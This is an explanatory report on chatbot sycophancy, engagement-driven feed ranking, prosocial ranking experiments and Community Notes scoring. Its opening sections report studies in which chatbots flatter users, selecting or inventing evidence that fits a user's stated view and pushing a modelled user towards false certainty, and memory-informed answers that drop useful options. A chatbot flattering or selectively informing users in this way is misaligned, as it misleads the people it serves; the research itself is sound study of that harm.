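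The test was deliberately hard. Each profile listed ten attributes, including health and economic status, and the researchers planted memories closely related to the question. Real profiles are less complete. Some users may also want a shorter list, and the people who judged the answers did not find them less useful in proportion to the change. But the test counted an option as lost only if it would have been useful to that particular person, so the drop from 81% to 40% is hard to explain as good tailoring.

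### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

The most alarming reports involve weeks or months of use. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 such cases documented by a group called the Human Line Project. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether this happens only to careless thinkers or could also happen to a perfectly careful one.

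In the model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out 50% sure of it. In each round she tells the chatbot one of the two opinions, with a probability that matches her confidence in it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. It reports one of them, and she revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

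An impartial chatbot reports one of its two facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just expressed, and may make it up. The chatbot responds only to her latest message and has no goal of convincing her of anything. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all. They first assumed the user believes every reply is impartial.

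The most instructive version of the sycophantic chatbot never lies. Suppose the user says that she thinks vaccines are dangerous. The chatbot needs only one of its two facts to fit. Both point to safety with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so in the remaining 64% of cases it can show her a true fact that suggests danger. An impartial chatbot would show her such a fact 40% of the time. She multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by the ratio of the fact's probabilities under the two hypotheses:

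new odds = old odds × (probability of the fact if dangerous ÷ probability if safe) = 1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 mean a 60% probability that vaccines are dangerous. A second fact of the same kind raises her estimate to 69%, and a third raises it to 77%. Every fact is true and her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly treats facts that the chatbot selected as random draws. If she knew how the chatbot had selected the first fact, she would compare the 84% chance that it would find at least one such fact if vaccines are dangerous with the 64% chance if they are safe. That fact would then raise her estimate only to 57%.

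The next table shows why the process can feed on itself. It gives the share of facts she sees that point to danger.

| Opinion she voices | Impartial chatbot | Truthful but sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are dangerous | 40% | 64% |
| Vaccines are safe | 40% | 16% |

While she is undecided, she voices each opinion half the time, and the sycophantic chatbot's two figures average 40%, the same as the impartial one's. As her worry grows, she voices it more, and the first row applies more often. Once she is about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, more than half of what she sees supports that belief, and on average she moves further from the truth. She can pass that point if just the first three facts she sees happen to be worrying. If a user happens to see reassuring facts first, the chatbot's flattery moves them towards the truth, so two people who start with the same beliefs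 can end up at opposite extremes.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent evidence, it happened in half of the conversations. The rate rose significantly even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to facts lowered the rate but did not remove the effect.

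Warning the user also helped. In that version, she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how sycophantic it is. False certainty became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, she noticed the flattery and discounted it. Selectively chosen facts harmed a warned user more than made-up ones, probably because they are harder to recognise as flattery. Torres and Allan Brooks, another well-known case, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

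The model proves that such a spiral can happen even when the user reasons well, but it doesn't measure how often one does. The user in the model consults nobody else, while a real person has friends and a doctor. She also starts out giving the false belief a 50% chance, and hardly anyone starts near even odds on living in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. Even if a company verified every sentence its chatbot writes, some users could still be badly misled by which true sentences it picks.

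### Advice that brought people closer together

If sycophancy affected most people as it does in the simulation, people who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with about 1,500 American adults. They also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move apart.

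Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or whether to support a policy that would raise incomes and cause inflation. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to an ordinary chatbot, talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decide without a chat. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

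The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chat. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in ten of the 30 tasks, while people moved apart in only one. Where a correct answer existed, the chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument. It brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than people who had no chat.

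Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot gave users information along with the flattery. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but the rest did not, and people moved closer together when it raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. The researchers also suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which makes sense if experience teaches people to discount praise. Such users resemble the warned user in Chandra and colleagues' model more than the trusting one.

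The result fits with Cheng and colleagues' experiments better than it first appears to. In both studies, more flattery kept people closer to their original views. Cheng and colleagues measured the harm from flattery by comparing a flattering chatbot with an unflattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared a chatbot with no chatbot, and found that in their tasks the benefit of the information outweighed that harm. The balance may be different in a quarrel, where a person badly wants to be right and has told the chatbot only one side. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and other tasks, but none of their tasks involved a friend or relative.

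The two studies also differ on what users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot that flattered them to one that did not. Both findings can be true if people like roughly the amount of flattery in current products. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models and found that average sycophancy was close to their ordinary chatbot's, with no upward trend over time.

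Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence comes from short conversations about unfamiliar decisions, with a chatbot that knew nothing else about the user. It doesn't cover the memory profiles that raised agreement so much in Jain and colleagues' study, or the weeks of conversation that preceded the reported delusions. On entrenched opinions, they cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarized political issues, although more openly sycophantic versions sometimes did. They also cite Batista and Griffiths (2026), who suggest that using AI can strengthen people's habit of seeking evidence that confirms a first guess.

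### The same answer for everyone

Convergence can be good or bad. It is good when people's estimates of a tax bill move closer together and closer to the correct figure. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants converged about as much on questions without a correct answer, such as how much money to give a stranger. They may have thought of something new, such as how much the money might mean to the stranger, or simply absorbed the chatbot's idea of a reasonable gift. They felt more confident that they had chosen what was best for them, but they would have felt that in either case, so their confidence doesn't show which happened.

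Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that chatbots give similar answers because they are trained with a single reward signal that averages many people's judgements. If 60% of the judges prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everybody. The judges are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, while the users live all over the world. When asked what a wedding looks like, models tend to describe a Western one. The argument is about what models produce and does not establish that people who read such answers come to think alike.

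Gârbacea proposes training models on individual preferences, within limits that apply to everyone. She accepts that this could create filter bubbles and lock people into their existing values. The experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues suggest that the danger is real. A company that strips out personal information moves its users towards a common answer, but adding that information risks telling each user what they want to hear. This conflict is less sharp for style than for substance. Many of Gârbacea's examples concern style, such as using plainer language for a beginner than for an expert, and a chatbot could do that without dropping any options or arguments.

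Many users may also receive the same answer because chatbots rely on the same source. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the *Washington Post* tested chatbots on questions about the vote. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the newspaper's finding that ChatGPT cited a website called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man controls the site, which he built with AI to influence such answers. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well. These results show how one person can reach users of several competing products at once, without personalization, although a citation does not show that an answer was wrong or that it changed anyone's vote.

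### Do chatbots moderate political opinion?

Some writers see the pull towards a common answer as an advantage. The philosopher Dan Williams argued in March 2026 that social media had moved influence from experts to the public, and that chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). He called this effect "technocratising" (Language Log, 2026, *AI ↔ Social Media?*). According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams was building on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had described chatbots as "epistemically converging", meaning that they bring people's pictures of reality closer together.

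Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, gives a commercial reason to expect this. Feeds earn money from attention, while AI companies build first for lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers, and the public gets the same models. If the effect exists, it could be large, since 42% of American adults in a 2026 Pew survey cited by Kotran said they used chatbots to search for information.

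The *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect by having several chatbots discuss politics with simulated users, whose opinions he took from survey data on real Americans. He reported in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that each chatbot nudged people "away from the most extreme positions". According to Hvylya, Grok drew users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left.

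The simulated users were themselves language models. In a critique for UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, 80% the user's original position and 20% the chatbot's reply. If a user stands at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the chatbot's reply is at 5, the formula puts the user at 9. It moves a user towards the middle whenever the reply is more moderate than the user, regardless of what a real person would have done. The simulation is therefore evidence of what chatbots say to people with strong opinions, but not of whether those people change their minds.

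Burn-Murdoch took the 20% from a persuasion study published in *Science*, apparently the one described in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). In that study, chatbots shifted real people's political opinions, most of all with arguments full of information, although the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate. Rosen-Birch objects that those chatbots were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot answering a question. His complaint that the simulation ignores sycophancy is only partly fair, because a chatbot that agreed with a simulated user would have given a reply closer to that user's position, and the formula would have recorded a smaller shift.

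*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to how far people's opinions move. In its experiment, 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement, and the others debated a chatbot that took a position. The participants' opinions hardly changed, but the chatbot's position moved considerably towards theirs, especially after they told it personal stories. When the chatbot had information about the participant's background and attitudes, both sides moved more. On contested subjects, a 20% shift towards the chatbot is therefore probably too high an estimate for an ordinary conversation, and the moderate reply that Burn-Murdoch recorded may become less moderate as the conversation goes on.

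The pull towards the centre would also depend on who uses which product. If people chose chatbots by their politics, as they have long chosen newspapers, conservatives might use Grok and liberals ChatGPT. Each group would then hear a milder version of its own side, and the two groups could remain almost as far apart as before.

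## Ranking feeds by something better than engagement

Companies rank feeds by predicted engagement largely because they can measure it. They can see every click, reply and pause, but they seldom learn whether any of it benefited the user. Someone may reply to a post because it taught her something or because it made her furious, and both replies count the same in the ranking. Engagement is therefore a proxy for benefit to the user, and a company that wants to repair its feed needs a better one.

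### How more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them without thinking. The well-meaning host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away. The platform in the paper's mathematical model makes the same mistake. Its only aim is to benefit its users, but it infers what they want from what they do.

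The user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side. Each item in the feed is worth v to her considered side while she is still interested, but takes time she could have spent on something else worth W. After each item, she is still interested with probability q. The item may also hook her impulsive side, with probability p, and then she goes on to the next one without deciding to.

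While she is interested, she looks at 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, the hooks keep her there for another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. Adding the two parts gives:

expected items = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1. The table shows what happens when the platform changes the other two numbers.

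| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hooks | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Some hooks | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Many hooks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| No hooks, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |

Adding many hooks raises use by 80% and cuts the user's benefit by 80%. Making the feed interesting for longer raises use by the same amount but nearly doubles the benefit. A company that counts only items per visit can't tell these two changes apart. If it keeps adding hooks, use rises until p passes about 0.83, when a visit does the user more harm than good and she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform varies only its hooks, the number of hooks that maximises use leaves the user with no benefit.

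In the model, adding some catchier items can raise both use and benefit for a while if those items are also worth more to the user. A company therefore can't just remove whatever is hard to put down. It needs evidence other than use to tell which items people value. The model treats what the considered side values as good for the user. It doesn't show how often real feeds resemble each row of the table, but asking users is one way to find out.

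### Asking users what they want to see

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

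Compared with a chronological list, the engagement ranking selected angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more tweets that expressed hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side (by 0.24). Its political tweets made readers feel worse about their opponents. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the political ones less than those in the chronological list (by 0.18).

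The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that user most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking. But almost all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common as in the engagement ranking. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore strengthen a user's echo chamber even as it makes the feed calmer.

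Milli and colleagues avoided much of this trade-off with a small adjustment. Many tweets tied because participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke those ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in like-minded content. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A company can choose from thousands, which may include civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to see.

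### Facebook's attempt at a better target

Facebook had tried to replace its own target five years earlier. In January 2018 it changed the ranking of its main feed to make it "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site and to get more out of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), which draws on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that the company also wanted to reverse the fall.

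The new target was a score called "meaningful social interactions". Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how staff built it in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, combined the answers with data from earlier experiments, and settled on points for each kind of interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
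|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

They multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. An insult of that length therefore earned as many points as a message of condolence, and even between strangers it earned nine times as many as an undiscounted like.

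The survey had asked people about kinds of interaction and relationship, but the documents don't mention any questions about what the posts and comments said. That omission soon mattered. In the summer of 2018, Facebook's surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that its most divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019 they recorded a Polish party's estimate that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the ranking change.

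Some of these witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and parties may prefer not to take responsibility for their own campaigns. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing since long before the company existed. But the company's surveys and its analysis of reshares were consistent with the complaints.

Press coverage focused on the "angry" emoji, as in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Reason (2021) objected that the "love" emoji earned the same points and that people used it about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. That objection is sound for emojis, but it does not apply to the 30 points for comments and reshares, which carried far more weight and which Facebook's own staff considered the main problem.

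Staff proposed several corrections, with mixed success.

| Correction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Give the angry emoji fewer points | Facebook cut it to 1.5 points and then planned to cut it to zero in the autumn of 2020 |
| Ignore deleted comments and comments of a single character | Planned for the same time |
| Stop favouring civic and health posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares | Made in spring 2020, after tests in which it reduced false content |
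| Do the same for all other posts | Held back in April 2020 |
| Give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts | Facebook announced wider tests in August 2021 |

Anna Stepanov, who led the team that proposed extending the change on reshares, wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. In 2018 he had publicly accepted that making this the new target might reduce engagement. Two years later he would not accept a material loss in the new target, because it, like engagement, consisted of comments, shares and reactions.

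Facebook had tested the score three times on part of its audience before launch. Those tests were unlikely to reveal the problem, because publishers have little reason to change what they post when only a small share of their readers have the new ranking. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization. Any replacement for engagement also has to withstand attempts to exploit it.

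### What bridging means

Facebook's score added up reactions from everyone, so a post could do well by exciting one side of a dispute or by starting a fight between the two sides. Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on both sides rate well. For example, it can score each post by the lower of the two sides' ratings.

Suppose each side in the city debating a charge for driving into the centre rates posts from 1 to 5. A furious attack on the council gets 5 from opponents of the charge and 2 from supporters. An explanation of who would be exempt gets 3 from both. The attack has the higher average, 3.5 against 3, but bridging ranks the explanation higher because its lowest rating is 3 and the attack's is 2. X uses a related method to choose which Community Notes to show under posts. Researchers also use "bridging" more loosely to describe posts with a constructive tone, regardless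 of who approves of them.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a 2026 experiment in which the university's Jason Burton and colleagues compared bridging with other rankings. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. The researchers used those votes to build three-post feeds for another 1,000 people, who stated their beliefs before and after reading.

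Showing people posts that their own side had approved left them more polarized and less accurate than any other selection did. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. Ranking posts by how much they were expected to improve the group's accuracy did improve it. Yet readers rated the feed that misled them most as more insightful, so a company that asked users which feed taught them most could end up choosing the most misleading one.

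The feed that did so badly showed only posts that the reader's own side liked, which made it more one-sided than any real feed. X's ranking, for example, gave Democrats more conservative posts than they got from the accounts they followed. The experiment also measured beliefs immediately after people saw three posts. Studying what happens in people's real feeds requires a different method.

### Hiding hostile posts on X

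Researchers can re-rank a real feed without the company's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges the feed before it appears on the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used such an extension on X in the summer before the 2024 US election for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*.

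A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that expressed at least four, which made up about a tenth of what participants saw. For a week, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. The study was completed by 1,256 people.

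| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, on a 100-point scale | +2.1 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while reading, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The effects were almost equal and opposite, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although each interval for warmth comes close to zero. The change in anger did not last after participants finished reading. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no difference in their feeds, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

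Meta's 2020 experiments had found no such effect, but they changed the order or sources of posts regardless of their content. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the posts most likely to cause hostility.

They also reported no statistically significant effect on use of X, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. In the group that saw fewer hostile posts, people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in its control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Differences of that size could easily be chance in such a small study, but a company would care about them if they were real.

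### Five rankings on three platforms

A much larger experiment followed within weeks. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a competition for new ranking algorithms, judged by a panel of academics. They used a browser extension to test three entries and two rankings of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people in the United States. The five rankings worked as follows.

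- Constructive posts up: moved posts and comments higher if software rated them as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- Constructive up, hostile down: did the same, and also moved insults, threats, scaremongering and moral outrage lower.
- Challenging stereotypes: replaced the most political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative speaking up for a Democratic politician.
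- Diverse approval: replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- Added news: inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

The next table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and the last three columns are in minutes of use per day. The user experience index is based on questions such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. "n.s." marks results not significant at the 5% level.

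| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 (n.s.) | −0.025 (n.s.) | −0.30 (n.s.) | +0.15 (n.s.) | −0.19 (n.s.) |
| Constructive up, hostile down | −0.042 | −0.016 (n.s.) | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 (n.s.) | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 (n.s.) |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 (n.s.) | −0.010 (n.s.) | +0.06 (n.s.) | −0.51 | +0.01 (n.s.) |
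| Added news | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 (n.s.) | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations on an index that combines questions about warmth towards each party and about having friends in it. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, from an average of roughly 40, but that result alone falls just short of statistical significance. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree drop with the long-term rise in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year, which would make it equal to two and a half years of that rise. The effect on the whole index equals about one year of the rise Cunningham used, which was 1.1 standard deviations over forty years.

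An effect of this size fits with Meta's null results, since by Cunningham's estimate those experiments could have missed it.

The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They also did not improve knowledge of current events, even when they added news. Users' experience got slightly worse, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own account of the project, suggests that the team had too little time to refine the rankings with users, or that news about political opponents is unpleasant to read.

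Diverse approval, the ranking closest to bridging in the strict sense, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization and clearly reduced use of X. The experiment was too small to tell the five rankings apart with confidence, so this does not prove that bridging is inferior. But the two rankings with significant effects worked in other ways. One inserted reliable news, and the other pushed hostile posts down as well as constructive ones up.

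### Was engagement sacrificed?

The paper's subtitle promises less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". Across X, Facebook and Reddit together, time spent fell by about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level. Relative to each site's average, time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit. It rose by about 11% on X, and nobody knows why it rose there. These changes look small in minutes only because participants spent few minutes a day on each site in the browser where the extension ran.

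That total combines different companies' platforms, so Meta would bear the loss on Facebook and get nothing from a gain on X. In 2020 Facebook turned down a correction because it might lower engagement, and the same executives would be hard to persuade to accept a 7% fall in time spent. The result is much more encouraging for X, since it suggests that the company's ranking wasn't the best one even for keeping people on the site.

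The paper's estimates of time spent for all five rankings together are almost identical, without explanation, to its estimates for the first two alone. On X, the simple average of the five separate results is a gain of about 0.13 minutes, well below the 0.32 reported for all five together. The pooled estimate need not equal that average, because the rankings started on different dates. Still, the gain on X is safer to rely on for the individual rankings than for the group.

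### Would the effects grow if a company adopted the rankings?

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a company made such a change for everyone, for three reasons. Their extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less polarized tend to share material that is less polarizing, and their friends would see it. Writers, politicians and publishers would also adapt their posts to the new ranking.

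The point about phones is the strongest, because participants received only part of the treatment. The spread between friends is plausible, but the experiment could not measure it. Facebook's experience after 2018 confirms that publishers respond to a change of ranking, and shows that they do so by producing whatever scores well. The volunteers were a tiny part of anyone's audience, so nobody had a motive to game the five rankings. If a whole platform rewarded posts that software rated as compassionate, campaigners would learn to write attacks in compassionate language.

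The long duration is a strength, since the effects of one-off persuasion usually fade. But three of the rankings did not start until October, and on Facebook not until 21 October, one to two weeks before the first follow-up survey. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, in January. Before launching a ranking, a company might also weaken it to protect engagement. Several members of the team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky, a smaller network, where some of these expectations will be tested on real users.

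*Can We Fix Social Media? (2025)* gives a reason to doubt that ranking is the whole problem. It simulated a platform where language models with different personalities could do little more than post, repost and follow one another. They still sorted themselves into echo chambers, a small elite got most of the attention, and users with extreme views had outsized influence. If the network of follows produces these patterns, changing the ranking leaves much of the cause in place. This fits the evidence from X that users keep following accounts the algorithm introduced after it is switched off. The simulation can suggest a mechanism but cannot establish how strong it is among people. Researchers use such simulations partly because companies increasingly restrict access to their platforms, according to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms (2026)*.

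### Who decides what counts as prosocial

Every ranking in the Challenge depended on somebody's judgement of what is good for a society to read. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped pay for the experiment, rated posts as constructive or hostile. The added news came from outlets that two rating organizations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both considered reliable. For the ranking that challenged stereotypes, team members set cut-offs by hand that excluded strongly partisan posts from either end of the spectrum.

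Jigsaw's definition of moral outrage covers anger or disgust at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards. An angry post about an official who actually took bribes would fit it, and so would much of what protest movements write. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such rankings raise serious ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. But a formula that lowers outrage does so whether or not the outrage is deserved.

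Bridging could avoid this difficulty by leaving the judgement to the public, but diverse approval relied on a language model's guesses about what average Republicans and Democrats would value, and the team did not systematically check those guesses. Real votes would solve that problem. But a post that needs approval from both sides would still fail if one side disliked it, however true or important it was, and people who belong to neither side still wouldn't count.

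Any company that adopts a prosocial ranking should also expect accusations of bias. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a euphemism for reducing the spread of conservative videos. Engagement ranking is no more neutral, since Facebook's staff decided that a comment was worth thirty likes, but it is easier to defend because the company can say that it gives people what they choose.

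Letting users choose how their feeds are ranked would take some of this power away from the company, and the feeds planned for Bluesky are meant to allow it. But most people may never use the option, just as most participants in the 2023 experiment on X were still using the default feed when the experiment began.

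## Correcting false and misleading information

The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not improve people's knowledge of current events. Companies also try to correct particular falsehoods directly. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the sharer's intentions. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. Someone who shares a fake cancer cure because he believes in it is spreading only misinformation, even if the seller who invented it was spreading disinformation.

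A company's product can contribute to false and misleading information in three ways. A feed spreads falsehoods that users post, a chatbot makes false statements, and propagandists can use a chatbot or image generator to prepare material that they publish elsewhere. To limit the spread of users' falsehoods, a company has to judge other people's speech. Its engineers can work directly on a chatbot's errors, because those are the company's own output. When propagandists use its product, the company sees what they asked for but often not where they published the result.

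### How Community Notes works

X's main remedy for false posts is Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software uses the ratings to select which notes everybody sees. X says its own teams cannot edit notes, so its engineers design the selection rule but leave users to judge each claim.

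Twitter at first selected notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, which allowed a large enough group to push through a partisan note. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that Twitter's researchers built to replace this rule. It predicts every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, from four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's term + note's term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

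The overall mean reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and the rater's term reflects how generous the individual rater is. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a single scale with zero in the middle. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that the product of these two positions is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's term is the helpfulness that the other parts cannot account for. This term is the note's score, which must be at least 0.40 for the note to appear.

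The software estimates people's viewpoints from their ratings, without being told which side anyone is on. It calculates the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. It also penalises large numbers, five times more heavily for the note's term than for viewpoints. The model therefore attributes as much as it can to people's viewpoints before attributing anything to a note's helpfulness.

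Suppose a post falsely says that the city's charge for driving into the centre will apply to ambulances. Note A calls this "another lie from the car lobby". Note B says that emergency vehicles are exempt and links to the council's plan. A hundred people rate each note. Of these, 85 support the charge (viewpoint +1) and 15 oppose it (viewpoint −1). The overall mean is 0.2, and all the raters are equally generous. These numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the penalties.

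| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who find it helpful | 85 of 85 | 68 of 85 |
| Opponents who find it helpful | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 85% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's score | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Under the old rule (84%) | shown | hidden |
| Under the new rule (0.40) | hidden | shown |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 for supporters and 0 for opponents. A viewpoint of 0.5 and a score of only 0.3 achieve this, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Another thousand approving supporters would not raise the score, since the model already predicts their approval. For note B, only a score of 0.6 gives the required prediction of 0.8 for both sides. Both notes are right about ambulances, but only note B was rated useful by people on both sides.

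The penalties also make the number of ratings matter. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that they work like 8.97 extra ratings of zero added to every note:

score = score without penalties × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 8.97)

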